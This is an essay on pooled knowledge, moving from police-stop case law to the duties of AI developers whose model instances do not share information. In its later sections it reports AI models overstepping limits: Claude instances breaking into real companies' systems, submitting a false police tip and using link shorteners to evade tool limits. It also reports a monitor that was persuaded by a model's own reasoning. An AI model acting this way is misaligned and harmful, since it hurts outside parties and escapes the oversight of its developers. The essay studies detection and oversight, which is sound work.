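In the *vertical* case, one officer acts on the instructions of another. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that officers may stop a man at another police department's request, even if they don't know the reason, as long as that department had reasonable suspicion. The court looks at the grounds of the person who gave the instruction and doesn't combine what different officers know. In *United States v. Turski* (2017), the Fourth Circuit therefore assessed two arrests for bank fraud by what the sergeant knew when he ordered them. Inadequate grounds remain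 inadequate when another officer acts on them. In *U.S. v. Patiutka*, as Rischbie recounts, the same court refused in 2015 to justify one trooper's search by another trooper's suspicion about a man's identification, partly because that suspicion didn't amount to probable cause.

In the *horizontal* case, no officer has sufficient grounds, but several officers' grounds would be sufficient if a court added them together. The government asked the Fourth Circuit to do this in *United States v. Massenburg* (2011). Two officers in Richmond, Virginia, were responding to an anonymous report of gunfire when they met four young men. One of them, Tyerail Massenburg, refused to let Officer Gaines search him. Gaines frisked him anyway and felt a gun. The other officer, Fries, had noticed a small bulge in Massenburg's jacket pocket but hadn't told Gaines, and the government wanted the court to count the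 bulge too. The court found that Gaines's own grounds were inadequate, since they amounted to little more than a vague report, a high-crime neighbourhood and a man who looked down while refusing to be searched.

The court refused because an officer deciding whether to search someone can't take into account what a colleague hasn't told her. She knows only that her own grounds are insufficient. If courts later added her colleagues' unspoken observations, she might search anyway, gambling that somebody else had noticed something. The vertical rule doesn't have this drawback. An officer who receives an order may not know the grounds for it, but she can infer that someone thinks they are sufficient, and that person has reason to be careful.

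Other courts had defended horizontal pooling by describing officers who work closely together as a team, or even a single organism. The Fourth Circuit asked why that should matter when the officer making the decision still doesn't know what the others have seen. It also pointed out that it had already refused to pool exculpatory evidence that one officer had and another didn't, although a single organism would know that evidence too.

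Federal appeals courts disagree about this. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Privette* (2023) sorts them into three groups.

| What courts require before they add officers' knowledge together | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|
| The relevant facts must have reached the officer who acted | Second, Fourth and Tenth Circuits |
| The officers must have been in some communication, but needn't have passed on those facts | The largest group, including the Fifth, Sixth, Eighth and Ninth Circuits |
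| The officers must have been working together, but needn't have communicated | First and Third Circuits |

Massachusetts belonged to the last group until its highest court interpreted the state constitution more strictly in *Privette*. A court may now pool officers' knowledge only if the officers were conducting a joint investigation with a shared purpose and were in close and continuous communication about it. The officer who acted must also have known at least some of the critical facts.

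The case concerned an armed robbery at a Boston petrol station shortly after half past three on a rainy morning. Three officers were looking for the robber. Doherty stopped a man on a nearby street about seven minutes after the first report, just as Dwan, who had been giving updates over the radio, arrived from the other direction. Dwan had heard a later description that mentioned facial hair, which the man had, but it was unclear whether Doherty had heard it. Lopez had found nobody in the streets he searched, which made it more likely that this man was the robber, but there was no evidence that Lopez had told anyone. The court added Dwan's knowledge to Doherty's and left out Lopez's. It then held that Doherty had reasonable suspicion even without Dwan's knowledge.

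The judges disagreed about the new test. Justice Cypher wanted to keep the old rule, under which it was enough that the officers were cooperating. She argued that whether a search is reasonable depends on the objective circumstances, not on an officer's state of mind, and that judges would struggle to reconstruct who had heard what. The uncertainty about Doherty's radio supports her second point. The majority replied that her approach would let police justify a stop afterwards by collecting pieces of information from any number of officers. By the majority's account, Justice Wendlandt thought that even the new test left too much room for such justification. The majority answered that officers chasing an armed robber can't stop to tell each other what they know.

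There is some reason to distinguish between Dwan and Lopez. Doherty was listening to a channel on which Dwan was reporting, so he could expect to hear if Dwan found another suspect, and he could infer something when Dwan didn't report one. He couldn't infer anything from Lopez's silence, because Lopez hadn't been reporting at all. But this distinction doesn't explain why Doherty should get credit for the facial hair. He could see the man's face, but if he had missed the later descriptions, he didn't know that a beard mattered.

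### Who pays for the silence

There is a good case for courts being readier to pool employees' knowledge against a company than to pool officers' knowledge to justify a search. Pooling against a company makes it bear the consequences of its employees' failure to talk to each other, which gives it a reason to help them share what they know. When courts pool officers' knowledge, the person searched bears those consequences instead, and police have less reason to ask what their colleagues know because they can rely on it anyway. The opposite approach would let an organisation use scattered knowledge when it was helpful and disown it when it was embarrassing.

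The courts haven't drawn the line there. The First Circuit pools knowledge in both situations. The Fourth Circuit, which first made the complaint about scraps of innocent knowledge, is sceptical in both. These would be the only consistent positions if what an organisation knows were the same for all purposes. Allsop's view that pooling depends on the particular statute or rule seems more sensible. A court deciding whether a company deserves punishment needn't use the same test as one deciding whether an officer was entitled to search someone's pockets.

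The product-safety agency has a duty to protect the public and power over manufacturers. Suppose an official who knows only about the scorch mark orders a recall on a hunch, and the letter about the blown fuses turns up a week later. The manufacturer could fairly complain that she lacked adequate grounds when she gave the order and was lucky. If she had done nothing and the house had burnt down, its owner could cite both files to argue that the agency should have acted, provided that it could reasonably have connected them. These complaints are compatible because the manufacturer's is about the evidence the official had, while the owner's is about how well the agency had arranged for its officials to have more.

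A 1972 Massachusetts case, which both sides discuss in *Privette*, closely resembles that of the inspectors. Police officers searching a flat for drugs found savings bonds with other people's names on them. The owner had already reported the theft at a police station, but the officers didn't know the bonds were stolen until one of their colleagues looked up a name on them and telephoned. The court refused to combine the report with what the officers had found, because they weren't working with the officers who had taken the report.

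## AI instances and their developers

In the Massachusetts case, a telephone call eventually connected the savings bonds with the report of their theft. Running copies of an AI model, called *instances*, often have no way to share information with each other. Suppose two owners of the faulty heater ask the same model for advice. The first tells one instance about a scorch mark near the switch, and it replies that such marks are common and usually harmless. The second tells another instance about two blown fuses and gets an equally sensible answer. The developer, which trained the model and runs it, stores both conversations, but nobody reads them. Together, the conversations give ample reason to warn the product-safety agency.

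### What instances have in common

Instances of one model run on the same *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They therefore have the same general knowledge and tend to make the same judgements, and they often have the same standing instructions. But each has its own conversation or task, and what it learns there normally doesn't reach the others.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Each happened during a security test in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The incidents comprised seven runs, and in each a single instance worked alone for between about 10 and 34 hours. Four of the runs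 used the same test and the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and in all four Claude attacked the same real company, which had a similar name to the fictional target.

Instances with identical weights can thus repeat a mistake without sharing any evidence about it. If one human inspector overlooks scorch marks, a colleague may still notice them, but if one instance dismisses them, thousands of others probably would too. On Brown's shared account of group evidence, the evidence of a fleet of instances would be roughly what the model learned in training and what its common instructions contain, and would exclude anything that only one customer had mentioned. On the pooled account, it would include everything that anyone had told any instance.

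Developers can narrow this gap by connecting instances. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In the industry, an *agent* is an instance that uses tools to carry out a task, whether or not it is an agent in the philosophical sense. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine and its own branch of the project's files, but all of them shared a store of finished work and a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged what they had done. Martin reports that during an earlier project, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. All these agents had the same weights, but each needed the shared records to use what another had found.

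### What kind of group a fleet is

A fleet of AI instances might be a plurality, a group agent or part of the developer. Collins's examples of group agents are groups of people, but her test, whether the group has a procedure for making decisions, is easy to apply to AI instances. Unconnected instances have no such procedure, even if they all give the same answer to the same question, as identical calculators would. So an unconnected fleet is at most a plurality, and it is one only if each instance is an agent in its own right.

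The team that proved Fermat's theorem comes much closer to being a group agent. Its lead agent was instructed to divide the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. The agents shared a record and had a way of fitting new work to what the team had already done. On Collins's account, whether the team could also be a *moral* agent depends on whether its members can recognise moral reasons.

The third possibility is that instances are part of how the developer finds things out. On Brown's functionalist view, a company can know something because an automated system has combined what its employees entered. An instance that runs one of the developer's tests could contribute to the developer's knowledge in the same way. An instance that answers questions for a bank's customers is better described as part of how the bank finds things out, even though the developer runs it. One developer's instances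 can therefore belong to many organisations, and the developer may have promised some of them not to look at their records.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a story set in 2030 to illustrate a related problem for lawyers. A man lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and some of the other agents involved no longer exist.

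Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification connects each AI action to a human who can answer for it. *Thick* identification picks out lasting AI entities with coherent goals, so that the law can give them incentives of their own. To achieve both, they propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would act through a secure digital certificate, and its AI managers would decide which other AIs could use the certificate and for what. Since an A-corp could lose money and computing power through its mistakes, its managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals.

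This way of counting is designed for incentives and may not give the right answer about evidence. Seventeen copies with one goal might count as a single agent when imposing a fine, even if none knew what any other had seen. However, an A-corp that had to pay for fires would have a reason to make its AIs share what they had seen, so the proposal could encourage better channels between them even though it doesn't mention any.

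There may be no single correct unit. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a stand of genetically identical aspens. Depending on one's purpose, the individual might be a single trunk or everything with the same genes, and a cutting planted elsewhere might or might not count as part of it. For judging what a group of instances could have worked out, the relevant unit is presumably all the instances with access to the same records. By that standard, the 1,000 agents form one group, but the two instances that heard about the heater don't, even though the instances in both cases could be running on the same weights.

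### What an isolated instance can owe

If an instance can have duties at all, the ability principle limits them to what it can do. The instance that heard about the scorch mark can't tell the other instance about the mark or ask it anything, so it has no duty to do either.

The instance can still advise the heater's owner to report the mark to the manufacturer or the agency. If the other instance gives the same advice and both owners follow it, the agency will have both signs. This would rely on customers to pass the information on, and many wouldn't bother, but the advice adds only one sentence to each conversation.

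An AI instance may have nobody to talk to during a test. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after trying and failing to abort its task. The company didn't discover this until August. A button for stopping the test and reporting a problem might have revealed the misconfiguration months earlier, though that is a guess. Providing such a button was clearly up to the people who built the test and those who ran it.

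If a developer could build a channel, its duty would have to be its own, with a more general content than the instance's, such as arranging for signs of danger to reach somebody who can use them. The instance's duty can't simply pass to the developer, because it would keep its content, and the developer can't owe anyone the news about a scorch mark that nobody there has heard of. The developer's duty would resemble the one that Collins says Médecins Sans Frontières has, to create roles it doesn't yet have.

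The argument works only if the developer already has some responsibility for the danger. Unlike a product-safety agency, the developer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't exist to find dangerous heaters. If it came across both signs, it should pass them on, but it doesn't follow that it should search its customers' conversations for faults in other companies' products. It has a much stronger duty to look for faults in its own model, because nobody else is in a position to notice if, for example, several customers' conversations together show that the model gives dangerous advice about wiring.

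Even instances that have a channel may use it badly if nobody has given them different roles. When a message costs 1, the two inspectors do best if one writes and the other doesn't. Two instances with the same weights and instructions, and nothing to tell them apart, have no basis for settling which of them should write, so the best they can do is leave it to chance. Suppose each writes with probability *p* when it finds a sign. If both signs are present, at least one message gets through with probability 2*p* − *p*², and between them the instances find 0.208 signs per heater model. On the earlier figures, the average gain per heater model is

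0.126(2*p* − *p*²) − 0.208*p*.

This peaks at only about 0.004, when *p* is about 0.17. A developer can raise it to 0.022 by adding a line to each one's instructions that makes one the writer and the other the reader. In Martin's experiment, the only structure the researchers imposed on the team was its division into one lead and 999 helpers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters in practice. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and responses, but they currently have trouble when they must deal with each other as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy.

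### How scale changes the duty

The total value of a channel worth 0.126 per case, like the inspectors', grows with the number of cases it covers. For a fleet handling 100 million cases, it would yield 12.6 million, so it would be well worth building even at a cost of 1,000,000.

However, scale helps only with the cost of building the channel. Reading the records also has a cost, which grows with the fleet. Suppose each case has two records, as in the heater case, and reading one carefully costs 0.5. Reading everything then costs 1 per case, far more than 0.126, and a bigger fleet increases the total loss. At that cost, no developer, however large, has a duty to read everything.

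A cheap first scan can change this. For its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, its stored records of what instances had done. The first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, for Claude to review. If a first scan costs 0.001 per record and careful reading still costs 0.5, the average cost of a two-record case falls to about 0.021. The channel then gains about 0.105 per case, provided that the scan misses nothing important, and recovers its building cost of 1,000,000 after about 9.5 million cases. So a large developer can have a duty to search its records when a small one doesn't, but only if it can search most of them cheaply.

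Scattered evidence is also harder to find with a scan. A web address is easy to recognise in a single transcript, but a scorch mark means little to someone who doesn't know about the fuses. A first scan for alarming conversations would therefore probably discard both the conversation about the scorch mark and the one about the fuses. As with the agency's files, there are far too many pairs to compare, so the developer would have to sort conversations by subject, such as heater model, before it knew which subjects were dangerous.

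Combining evidence can also intrude on people's privacy. The transcripts in Anthropic's search came from its red team (employees who attack its models to find weaknesses), other evaluations, training environments and similar logs. Searching those intrudes on customers much less than combining what two strangers told an assistant about their homes. A developer's *reachable evidence*, the evidence it could reasonably bring together, may therefore include nearly all of its own tests but rather little of what its customers say. Its ignorance of faults that show up in its tests is then harder to excuse.

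### If instances are not moral agents

Many people will object that an AI instance can't owe anybody anything. If instances aren't moral agents, then under the agency principle only the developer and its staff have duties.

One response is to deny that instances fall short. Most philosophers who believe in corporate duties don't think that companies have feelings, so on their view a lack of feelings can't rule out an AI system. An increasingly common view is that such a system could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions, for instance if it could understand moral reasons and act on them. Waltermann rejects the claim that AI systems cannot or should not be *legally* responsible because they aren't "real agents". But this point is about the law, and a legislature could make instances liable for failing to pass on information without showing that they had done anything morally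 wrong.

Accepting the objection changes surprisingly little. The developer's duty to build a channel depends on what the records contain, what they would be worth and who could arrange to read them, whether or not the instances have duties themselves. If instances are just equipment, their records are like instrument readings, and a company that installs a million instruments and never looks at the readings can hardly plead ignorance of everything they recorded.

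Whether an AI instance is a member of its developer or a piece of equipment matters to Collins's claim that a group can't fail in a duty unless one of its members has failed in one. Suppose a developer's managers set up a sensible system in which each instance logs anything that looks dangerous, and they test it regularly. An instance ignores this instruction, so a warning never reaches the staff and somebody gets hurt. If the instance is a member with duties, it has failed in one, and the case is consistent with Collins's claim. If it is equipment, no member has failed, and Collins could say that the developer hasn't failed either, because it took reasonable care and its equipment broke. That is plausible for a rare fault, but less plausible the more of the company's judgement depends on its instances, since an organisation could then escape obligations by using instances in place of the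 employees who might have failed in them.

### Records that nobody has read

The accounts of group evidence were developed for people, who keep their evidence from one conversation to the next. An instance may lose access to a conversation as soon as it ends. While the first owner was describing her scorch mark, an instance arguably had it as evidence. An hour later no instance has it, and no employee of the developer has ever had it. If pooled evidence is what at least one member has, the mark was part of the developer's pooled evidence only during the conversation. This seems wrong, because the developer can read the record just as easily afterward.

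One could count the stored record as evidence the developer has. That would make its pool of evidence enormous, and Brown's complaint that pooling gives groups evidence too easily would have even more force than it has for human groups. On Hedden's structural account, whether the company has the evidence depends on how it uses its records, which it can change without altering the records themselves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic on 31 August 2026, describes a new program that detects in real time when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic had also begun to run automated monitors over the transcripts of recent tests. These changes made a transcript of a break-in less like a document the company merely stores and more like something it remembers,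 at least for the kinds of event that the monitors can recognise.

When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on past incidents, it missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor. Other instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to think that the system was real when researchers showed them the tool outputs one at a time, without what came before. The instances that saw less judged better because the full record contained the original instance's bad reasoning as well as the evidence, so pooling everything in one place isn't always the best way to learn from it.

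These failures to notice differ from the heater case because a transcript of a break-in is enough by itself to show that there was a break-in. For such evidence the developer needs a reader, whereas the heater case requires some way of bringing two records together.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on other people's websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal effects.

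The form attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay was one of the things that angered the police.

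A single person could have held the relevant evidence in this case. The transcript presumably showed which page Claude was on and what it typed, so anyone who read it would have had reason to contact the police. The police also had a record of the tip, which they found in the website's files, labeled as spam, after Anthropic called. Fortune adds that the tip had never reached an officer. The police record probably didn't indicate that an AI had written the tip, but Anthropic could see what had happened without it.

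Whether Anthropic was to blame for not knowing depends on what one could reasonably have expected it to do. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing transcripts in July. It started with security tests that should have had no internet access, and looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins before turning to milder ones. This order was sensible, and it partly excuses the delay after the review began.

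It is a weaker excuse for having no check in place on 18 July. A test that has a model carry out tasks on random live pages will sooner or later lead it to a form that it shouldn't submit. Somebody could have foreseen this without knowing which form, and could have required approval before the model submitted anything. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case the company described, and that it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tools were reliable. Anthropic could certainly have cut off access in July. But it didn't publish how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often such behaviour occurred, so outsiders can't work out how useful an earlier check would have been.

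The more serious break-ins raise the same question. Members of Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the members saw nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Anthropic found that batch, which contained the incident from January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group.

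Outsiders alerted Anthropic in other cases too. The operator of one of the link-shortening services contacted the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors were using its models without permission. The route they used had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Because the company can act so quickly once it knows about a problem, it has good reason to spend more on detecting problems.

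The cases in the October findings suggest a general tendency only when taken together. A model that uses a link shortener to get round a limit may seem merely resourceful, and one improperly submitted form may look like an isolated slip. Anthropic calls the tendency "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A single case might justify an apology to a website's owner, but the tendency justifies changing how the company trains its models, which Anthropic says it is doing. No instance could have discovered the tendency from its own task, and neither could a website's owner, so if anyone had a duty to look for it, the developer did.

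### Whether agents pool what they know

Letting instances share information with each other may not spare a developer this work. Psychologists have found that groups of people often fail to pool what they know, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. In 1985 Stasser and Titus introduced the *hidden profile*, a decision problem in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that each member alone has.

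Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into HiddenBench, a test for AI models. In one of its problems, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that one town has hotels ready and can be reached over a bridge, that another has shelter and volunteers and can be reached through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents have facts that rule out the tunnel in the same way. The right choice is the hill, which also has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

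On three such problems, human participants who each had only some of the facts were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards. Those who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 per cent of the time. For the model GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. Discussion closed just over half of the accuracy gap between partial and full information for people, and just under a third of it for the model.

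The full test has 65 problems. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated problem only if agents with all the facts solved it at least 80 per cent of the time and agents with only some of the facts solved it at most 20 per cent of the time before discussion. They then tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and every agent in a team used the same model. The teams were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. The best team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1 per cent. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano at all.

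GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three initial problems rose from 10.8 per cent after five rounds of discussion to 23.3 per cent after fifteen, then fell to 13.3 per cent after twenty. Bigger teams gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three and by less than 1 point in teams of seven. However, there were only five problems for teams of seven, and teams of six did better than teams of five. *Consilience* (2026), a later study that builds on HiddenBench, likewise warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better collective reasoning.

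Li and colleagues changed the discussion rules for 18 of the problems to find out whether the agents had trouble sharing facts or using them.

| What the team did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the problem freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed it while another agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each gave one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then summed up and voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
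| Each disclosed everything it knew at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up or ask for them. If the agents had duties, these would be failures of duties to share and to ask. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy on the three initial problems to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. Accuracy rose much more when the rules of discussion made sharing automatic. *BASIS* (2026) uses the same 65 problems to test a different instruction, which asks each agent to consider what the others may know or lack, and then, for example, to ask a specific question or supply missing evidence.

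These results may understate what newer models can do. The models that Li and colleagues tested are more than a year old, and the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's theorem shared their work well enough to finish in just over a day. But those agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, so each knew what the others needed. In a hidden profile, as in the heater case, no member knows which facts matter to the others. The proof is therefore weak evidence that a team of newer agents would connect the scorch mark with the fuses.

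The experiments bear on what one can reasonably expect of a developer, though none of the studies draws a moral conclusion. If a small team of instances holds a handful of facts, and making them disclose everything nearly always leads to the right answer, then the developer can reasonably be expected to make them do so when much is at stake. This expectation doesn't extend to a whole fleet, because no instance could read hundreds of millions of transcripts the way four agents can read everything that each of them knows. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what goes into the common record and how to sort it.

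Suppose a developer connects the two instances that heard about the heater and asks them whether that heater model is safe. Judging by the experiments so far, they might well agree that it is, since both start with that opinion. If the developer first has each instance list every oddity that an owner has mentioned, the scorch mark and the blown fuses will appear together. A developer that knows of these experiments and skips that step can't excuse itself after a fire by saying that its instances were free to talk to each other.
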